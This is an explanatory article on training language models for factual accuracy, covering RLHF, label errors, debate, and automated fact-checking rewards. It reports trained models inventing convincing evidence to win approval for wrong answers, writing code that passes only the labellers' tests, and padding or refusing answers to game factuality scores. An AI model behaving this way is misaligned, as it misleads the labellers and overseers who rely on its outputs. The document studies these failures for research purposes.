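| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were correct barely more often. The labellers tried just as hard as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

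The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so labellers had to rely on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the labellers wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

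The programming study also shows how much labellers can agree for reasons other than the truth. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If correctness alone linked their verdicts, the correlation between labellers would be about 0.49², or 0.24. The rest must come from shared habits or from programs that look right to everyone. The simple tests that most labellers wrote are a likely cause.

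### A dispute about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading experiment had made honesty very difficult. The reward model never received the story, so it could not identify the right answer. The policy received only a short opening section, which contained enough information to answer the question in roughly one case out of eight. When they ran the experiment themselves, the trained model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

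They then repeated the training with the general reward, but used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story. They also let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounted for most of the gain.

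The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that people in an earlier study had also judged arguments without the full story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those people had other help, and that the original paper does not mention the restriction. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but think the experiment greatly exaggerates the effect.

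Their criticism of the training is convincing. A reward model without access to the story approves right and wrong answers about equally often. J is then close to zero, so training can improve little except how persuasive the answers are. The same would happen with real labels on claims that labellers cannot check. When the reward model could check the answers, giving correct ones became a good way to earn the reward.

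The human results are harder to dismiss, because the labellers had the whole story and still approved about two thirds of the wrong answers after training. In programming, the cuts were less severe and affected about a third of the problems. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study, so their result doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing.

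### Why unpunished falsehoods may spread

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues had already argued that reinforcement learning from human reactions does not produce truthful systems by default. Since training makes well-rewarded outputs more common, their argument needs only three more steps:

1. People don't reliably penalise falsehoods, because checking a statement takes time, while anyone can quickly tell whether it is witty or appealing.
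2. Some falsehoods therefore earn high rewards.
3. The policy learns what kinds of statement these are and produces more of them.

For this to happen, the system only has to produce plausible falsehoods and learn which kinds of statement score well. It does not need to intend to deceive anyone, or even to have a clear idea of what truth is.

Evans and colleagues had rewards such as clicks and sales in mind, so the argument applies to factuality labels only if paid labellers also fail to reliably penalise falsehoods. The experiment on assertive texts suggests that this can happen, at least when labellers work quickly.

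The connection between the last two steps is the weakest. A falsehood becomes more common only if it earns more reward than the other answers the policy could give to the same question. If labellers approve 60% of false answers about a subject and 80% of true ones, training will still favour the truth, even though most false answers are approved. Training will favour the falsehood if those rates are reversed, perhaps because the truth sounds odd.

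The argument is therefore a good reason to expect falsehoods on questions where labellers usually prefer the wrong answer. We can't infer from it how common such questions are, and Evans and colleagues conclude only that the system will probably produce some falsehoods.

### Do predictable errors only cost some accuracy?

Researchers also disagree about how serious labellers' predictable errors are. Some expect these errors to make the model slightly worse, much as other noise does. Others expect a capable reward model to learn the errors as thoroughly as it learns everything else, and a policy trained on its scores to exploit them.

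In an experiment that both sides cite, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with 20 noisy labels for every reliable one (*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, 2017). When the noisy labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, about 14% of the labels on images of a given digit were correct, and each of the nine wrong digits accounted for about 9.5%. The networks still learned the task well.

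The researchers then concentrated the errors on particular wrong labels, so that a 1 might be mislabelled as a 7 more often than as a 4. This made little difference as long as the right label remained the most common by at least a small margin. When the most common wrong label became as common as the right one, accuracy fell to roughly 50%.

The pessimists seem to be right that the network simply learned the most common label, whereas the optimists think the result shows that a network can ignore even a strong bias in its labels. The most common label will be wrong wherever most labellers make the same mistake. Random noise has a similar limit. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks can tolerate random noise up to a flip rate of 50% when there are two possible labels.

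A reward model is also more sensitive to label errors than these results suggest, because the digit test counts only the network's first choice. If a fifth of the 1s are labelled 7, the network may learn to give each 1 a 20% probability of being a 7, but its first choice is still 1, so the test records no mistake. A reward model turns such probabilities into a score. Labellers' preference for confident wording therefore raises the score of confident answers even if most labellers choose correctly.

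In OpenAI's experiments on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, stronger models copied fewer of the weaker model's mistakes, but they copied many more when the mistakes were easy to predict. Labellers who reliably trust assertive answers make predictable mistakes of this kind.

The digit experiment fixed the share of wrong labels in advance, but a policy can change that share by changing what labellers see. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, labellers approved 41% to 47% of wrong answers before the policy was trained and 65% to 70% afterwards. Most wrong answers were then labelled incorrectly, which is the point where the digit networks failed. The restricted training probably exaggerated this shift, but it shows how an error can grow once a policy is rewarded for it.

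Language models start by imitating text, and the KL penalty keeps them fairly close to where they started, so bizarre manipulation is unlikely. This offers much less protection against flattery, false confidence or one-sided evidence, because these are all common in ordinary writing.

### Checking more, relabelling and hearing the other side

One reply is that labellers can check most everyday claims, so shared misconceptions should affect only a small fraction of labels. Labellers' high agreement on short factual answers is consistent with this, but agreement alone cannot rule out shared errors.

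Labellers may not check everything they could. In Wen and colleagues' study, labellers had the evidence in front of them but only three minutes, and they made many mistakes. The test's designers had established the right answers by asking three to five people who had no time limit. Giving labellers more time and better access to sources should therefore remove a good deal of shared error, though each label would cost more. It will help less with selective citing, where everything the labeller checks is correct.

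Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes. This helps against overoptimisation, when the reward model no longer matches the labellers. In OpenAI's summarisation project, new human labels showed that people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the reward model's score kept rising.

New labels do not help if the labellers are wrong. The human study by Wen and colleagues in effect refreshed the labels by collecting new verdicts on the trained policies' outputs. The labellers approved more of the wrong outputs than before, so a reward model retrained on their verdicts would have learned to approve such outputs too.

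*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes changing the preference formula to account for how well a labeller can judge each comparison. In a test where labellers were likely to be unreliable, the resulting model gave more weight to factuality than existing methods did. But a developer who uses this approach needs some idea of where labellers go wrong, and can't get that from labellers' agreement with each other.

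The most direct remedy for selective evidence is to show labellers the evidence that an answer left out. In *debate*, which Nakano and colleagues suggested but did not test, models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim. One model might cite the two trials in which turmeric helped, and its opponent would cite the eight in which it didn't. The labeller could then compare the two cases without searching for the missing trials.

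Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, which reported that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. But Wen and colleagues also warn that researchers have rarely tested debate, critiques and similar aids on subtle, misleading errors.

The experts in the DeepFact study also became much more accurate when they weighed a challenger's evidence against their own reasoning. But those challengers were fact-checkers and had not been trained to persuade the expert. A debater rewarded for winning could learn to exploit the same weaknesses in labellers that any other policy could, and its opponent would have to expose the trick in terms the labeller could follow.

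## Automated and AI-assisted factuality labels

Checking facts by hand is too slow to supply the reward for long answers. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one AI-written biography. Checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000, or $4 each. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 4,000 questions with four answers to each. At the fact-checkers' rates, checking those 16,000 answers would have cost about $64,000 and taken about 2,400 hours, and training would have had to pause while people checked each batch.

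A reward model is fast enough, but it only predicts what a labeller would say, without looking anything up. Researchers have therefore built programs that do the labeller's whole job, including searching for evidence.

### How a program checks an answer

Most of these programs work in much the same way as SAFE, a checker from 2024 that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *VERIFACT*. When the result serves as a reward, there are five steps:

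1. **Split.** A language model breaks the answer into separate claims.
2. **Complete.** It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name.
3. **Search.** The program looks for relevant passages, on Google in SAFE's case and in Wikipedia in some others.
4. **Judge.** A language model decides whether the passages support the claim.
5. **Score.** A formula turns the verdicts into a reward.

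Like WebGPT's labellers, the program judges support rather than truth.

SAFE can make errors before it searches for anything. Four people examined 451 claims that SAFE extracted from chatbot answers and found that 12.7% were incomplete. About half of the incomplete claims had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20% to 50% if people stopped wanting gold jewellery, and SAFE's version left out the condition about jewellery. The later steps then judge a claim that the answer never made. SAFE also missed claims that linked two other claims, for instance as cause and effect, about once per answer.

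### What different scores encourage

Suppose someone asks a model who Ada Lovelace was, and it replies: "Ada Lovelace was born in 1815. Her father was Lord Byron. She translated an article about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine. The translation appeared in 1843. She died in 1862." The first four claims are true, but she died in 1852.

A developer could reward the share of claims that are correct, the number of correct claims, or the absence of any error. The table compares this answer with four others the model might have given.

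| Answer | Share correct | Number correct | 1 if no errors, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five claims | 0.80 | 4 | 0 |
| The four true claims | 1.00 | 4 | 1 |
| Only the year of birth | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| All five claims and ten true facts about Victorian London | 0.93 | 14 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | No claims to score | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding the share of correct claims encourages short answers, because a single safe claim earns the maximum reward. It also lets a model offset an error by adding easy facts, since an extra claim raises the expected share whenever it is more likely to be right than the average claim already in the answer.

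Rewarding the number encourages padding and guessing, since a wrong claim costs nothing.

If any error fails the whole answer, every additional claim adds risk. An answer with 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, passes only 36% of the time. "I don't know" always passes, unless the developer treats it separately. Researchers use both this all-or-nothing score and the share of claims that are right, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes training with each as a baseline for its own method.

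Chen and colleagues combined three terms to prevent the obvious tricks:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is close to the share of claims that are supported, but because 1 is added to T, a response with one claim scores only 0.50 if that claim is supported, compared with 0.80 for a response with four claims, all supported. The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance. The judge is a language model, and λ and μ set the weights.

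The weights can change which answer earns the higher reward. Suppose the judge prefers the answer with the four true claims about Lovelace over the reference, but does not prefer the answer padded with facts about London over it. If μ is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, the four-claim answer earns 0.92 and the padded answer earns 0.90. Raising λ to 0.1 increases these rewards to 1.06 and 1.15, so the padded answer earns more despite its error.

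Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with different versions of the reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
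| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with share and detail scored very well on the two factual measures, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. The model had learned to add true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes described him as an immigration attorney, stated that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

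Other projects add different safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, and adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for length. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward for the final answer and another for each reasoning step that the evidence supports.

### Preferences made without labellers

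Tian and colleagues developed FactTune, an early version of this approach. They had a model write ten biographies of each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 split the biographies into claims, and a small fact-checking model compared the claims with the person's Wikipedia article. In every pair of biographies, the one with the larger share of supported claims became the preferred answer, and the researchers trained on these pairs with DPO.

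The best 7-billion-parameter model got 10.5% of its claims in biographies wrong, compared with 25.2% for Llama-2-Chat, a model of the same size that Meta had trained on human preferences. On medical questions, the error rate was 21.7% instead of 36.4%. These are relative drops of 58% and 40%. The model reduced its errors mostly by leaving out false claims, since correct claims per biography fell only from 19.0 to 17.1.

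This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant and the new models were trained on exactly these tasks. When Tian and colleagues applied FactTune to Llama-2-Chat, errors fell by about a third in biographies and an eighth on medical questions.

Paid annotators also checked an earlier model's claims against the same Wikipedia articles. The share of correct claims in biographies rose 26 points by the annotators' count and 25 by the program's. On medical questions, it rose 18 points by the annotators' count and 27 by the program's. The improvement was real in both cases, but the program overestimated the medical one.

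A second version of FactTune used no outside source. It turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times, and scored the claim by how often the most common answer appeared. The resulting model got 15.4% of its claims in biographies wrong, still much better than Llama-2-Chat. However, the claim scores measure how consistent the model is, so a myth it repeats all 20 times gets the highest score. The method is therefore better suited to catching made-up details than popular misconceptions.

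To count matching answers, the program needed a test for whether two differently worded answers meant the same thing. The model trained using a crude rule that compared their words got 84.0% of its claims in biographies correct, compared with 79.4% for the model trained using GPT-3.5's judgment. Tian and colleagues suspect that the crude rule always erred in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 erred in both. If so, systematic error did less harm than noise here, because an error that lowers both answers' scores equally does not change which one scores higher.

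### Separating factuality from helpfulness

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that the usual way of training an assistant can make it produce more false claims. Before it was trained to follow instructions, Llama-2 70B, prompted with a few examples, wrote biographies in which 53.1% of the claims were supported. Supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people lowered that share to 44.7%. Training on preferences for helpful answers then made the biographies longer, and the average number of false claims in each rose from 26.8 to 35.0.

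A pilot study with a smaller model showed that even accurate labels can make a model less accurate. Lin and colleagues gave one copy of the model access to search results, which made its biographies more accurate on average. They then trained the ordinary model to prefer those biographies to its own. The share of supported claims fell to 23.5%, compared with 41.6% when they trained it on the best and worst of its own biographies. The preferred biographies contained facts that were new to the model, and the researchers concluded that it is safer to choose among answers the model can already produce.

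FLAME treats factual requests separately. The model classifies each instruction by whether it needs a factual answer, as a request for a short history of coffee does. If it does, fine-tuning uses the model's own answers instead of human ones. The preference stage then uses two sets of answer pairs, one chosen for helpfulness and one for the share of supported claims.

In the resulting biographies, 47.9% of claims were supported, compared with 42.3% after the usual training. An AI judge rated the two models about equally helpful, preferring FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time. Training on only the factual pairs, after the usual fine-tuning, produced a similar share of supported claims (47.1%), but the judge preferred that model's answers only 40.8% of the time. This supports the earlier worry about reducing everything to one overall preference, because a model could do well on factuality or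 helpfulness without doing well on the other.

### Rewarding "I don't know" and agreement with evidence

*TruthRL* deals with short questions that have a reference answer. A language model compares each reply with the reference, and the reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model being trained has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it should answer only when p is above 50%.

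Changing the reward for "I don't know" moves this threshold. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B answering factual questions with search results supplied.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
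| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and reduced the right ones by less than four points. *TruthRL* recommends 0, but it measures success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 optimises. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as may be the case in medicine, the setting in the last row could be better.

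The method also depends on recognising correct answers. When a simple rule replaced the language model that compared answers, the policy learned to say "I don't know" to nearly everything. It was wrong 3.6% of the time and essentially never gave a correct answer. The rule probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording. If a checker recognises fewer than half of the correct answers, answering loses points on average even when the model is certain.

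*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded agreement with evidence. In its medical experiment, a model read a patient's hospital record and proposed diagnoses with reasons. The reward gave a weight of 1 to the correct format, 1 to matching the recorded diagnoses and 2 to evidence. The evidence score was the probability that a passage from the record or a reference text implied the stated reasons, minus the probability that it contradicted them, as estimated by a separate model.

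For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the share of diagnoses that were correct and backed by evidence rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, while the share that were wrong and contradicted by the evidence fell from 11.6% to 2.4%. This was the best result of five. For a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the share that were correct and backed by evidence rose only from 31.0% to 38.0%.

Tamo and colleagues then repeated the measurement with a second checker that was not used in training. All five models still improved, but by 1 to 16 points, compared with 5 to 30 under the original checker. The researchers attribute the difference to the second checker's lack of medical training. Another possible reason is that the policies had partly learned to produce answers that the first checker scored highly. Neither checker tests whether the evidence itself is correct.

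Automated judges are also used earlier in training. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a strong model judge possible continuations of a text during a smaller model's pretraining, the stage in which a model normally just learns to predict words. They report a relative improvement of 36.2% in factuality over ordinary pretraining. However, the judge treats the original document's continuation as the truth, so it may reward the model for repeating a myth in the document.

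### Do the gains hold up?

Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods of this kind, including FLAME and Chen and colleagues' reward, first in a set-up close to the original and then all on one 8-billion-parameter model with the same tests. No method's original results held up in full. FLAME still improved factuality, but the judge preferred its answers to those of the model trained the usual way only 37.7% of the time, so it no longer matched that model in helpfulness.

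On the shared tests, no method substantially improved on the model before training. This is limited evidence against Chen and colleagues' reward, because the reproduction used a tenth as much training as the original and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. But it does show that the methods are less dependable than their published results suggest.

Some apparent gains came from how the tests counted short answers and refusals. A model trained with a method called FAITH learned from short reference answers, so it replied to requests for biographies with at most one sentence. It had the highest share of supported claims, at 37.4%, but made only 0.4 supported claims per biography. Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model should decline unless it is at least two thirds sure. The published KnowRL model declined most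 questions in one test, but its score still rose from 2.0 to 5.7, mainly because the measure ignored refusals.

Amatya and colleagues also found that Chen and colleagues' reward rises as an answer includes more true but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of the biographies by the model they trained with this reward. The rate was 36% to 46% across all the methods that wrote long answers, so this model had not learned to pad more than the others. The original experiments with different weights are better evidence that a policy will exploit this weakness.

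### Automated and human labels compared

A program and a careful person seem about equally accurate on ordinary claims when given the same search results. In Amatya and colleagues' audit of 300 claims, VeriScore, a successor to SAFE, matched the joint verdict of two people 84% of the time. Each person was right about 87% of the time, by the earlier estimate.

The quality of the program matters much more for difficult claims from AI-written research reports. According to the University of Washington article on DeepFact, Huang and colleagues' own checker matched 83.4% of the labels in their test set. The best conventional fact-checking program matched 58.5%. DeepFact's experts, working alone, had scored 60.8% on a different set of claims. The comparison also favours the new checker because the team had used AI checkers to revise the labels.

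VeriScore's rejections were wrong more often than its acceptances. Where the two people agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as an invented one if its search finds no support for it. It accepted 35% of the untrained model's claims in biographies, but about 57% were supported if the audit's rates apply to them. Training a policy on these verdicts therefore rewards it for choosing well-documented facts over obscure claims, whether or not the obscure claims are true.

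Programs can also give inconsistent results. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Averaging several runs would reduce the effect of this noise on the score, but it would not remove differences caused by the choice of reference source or AI judge. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points and changed the ranking of the methods. Replacing the AI judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA.

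The developer of an automated labelling program has to choose one source and one judge, and the program repeats their errors across all its labels. Human labellers tend to make different mistakes from one another, so an answer that fools one may not fool the next. A policy trained against a single program can try thousands of answers and learn whatever earns a high reward.

Testing with a different checker offers some protection. The *TruthRL* result barely changed under three different AI judges, although all three compared the answers with the same references. Chen and colleagues used different language models for training and testing, but both sets followed VeriScore's procedure. Because of the cost, the researchers did not have people confirm the result.

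Automated labels are much cheaper than human labels, and they can be produced quickly. Chen and colleagues cut the time to check an answer from two minutes to less than five seconds by running many steps at once on 32 powerful graphics processors. This speed makes it practical to label the model's newest answers throughout training, which WebGPT's developers could not do. *TruthRL* suggests that doing so can help considerably. Its score is right answers minus wrong answers. Training on a fixed set of preferences reached 6.8. Refreshing the preferences between rounds reached 28.0 after three rounds but fell to 19.0 after a fourth, and labelling new answers continuously reached 37.2.

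### Labellers with AI help

A program can also help human labellers instead of replacing them. DeepFact's experts became far more accurate when they reviewed an AI checker's challenges to their verdicts.

How the labeller handles disagreements determines whether such a pair does better than either member alone. Suppose an expert is right on 75 claims in 100, a checker is right on 85, and their errors are independent. Both will be right on about 64 claims, only the checker on about 21, only the expert on about 11, and neither on about 4.

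In DeepFact's first round, experts accepted 80% of the good challenges and resisted 83% of the bad ones. At those rates, an expert would accept about 17 of the checker's 21 good challenges and keep about 9 of the 11 right answers it challenged. Together, the expert and the checker would end up with 90 right answers, more than either alone.

A labeller who relies too heavily on the checker loses this advantage. Someone who accepts every challenge ends up with the checker's score of 85, so their labelling adds nothing. The contractors who secretly copied a chatbot's verdicts are an extreme case.

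An expert who rejects a checker's good challenges does more harm as the checker improves. If the checker were right about 97 claims in 100 and the expert still rejected a fifth of its good challenges, the pair would get only 94 right, because the expert would correct about two of the checker's errors and add about five new ones. It would then be better to send the expert only the claims that the checker is unsure about.

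Neither arrangement helps when the expert and the checker make the same mistake, because nobody reviews the claim. If labellers record their own verdict first, as the experts did, the organiser can at least see whether they disagree with the program before it influences them. The organiser can also have the program split the answer into claims and collect passages without giving a verdict. This saves time and gives labellers no verdict to copy, but passages from a one-sided search can still mislead them.

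### The work left for people

Research on automated rewards doesn't show how much AI companies rely on them. Most models in these experiments have 1 to 70 billion parameters, and Meta's products don't necessarily use the methods its researchers publish. Companies still pay for human ratings, as contractors were rating ChatGPT's answers in 2026.

Even when a reward is fully automated, people have to decide what reward "I don't know" should get, which sources count as support, and how to weigh detail against relevance. The experiments with different rewards show that these choices can change a model's behaviour as much as the quality of the verdicts does.

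People also have to check the automated checker's accuracy. Chen and colleagues' 16,000 training answers contained roughly 600,000 claims, at an average of about 40 per answer. An audit of 300 claims measures a checker's accuracy to within about four percentage points, at a tiny fraction of the cost of labelling them all. The sample should include both accepted and rejected claims, because the error rates for the two groups can differ as much as VeriScore's did. Developers should also repeat the audit during training, since a policy may learn to produce the kinds of claims that the checker gets wrong.

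The remaining human labels will increasingly concern the hardest cases, such as claims with mixed evidence or claims on which two checkers disagree. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, both people decided that 24 of the 300 extracted claims were not claims. An ambiguous procedure does more damage here than in ordinary labelling, because a developer who adjusts a checker to match a few hundred human verdicts will carry any error those verdicts share into every label the checker produces. By contrast, one wrong label among WebGPT's 16,000 comparisons had little effect on the reward.
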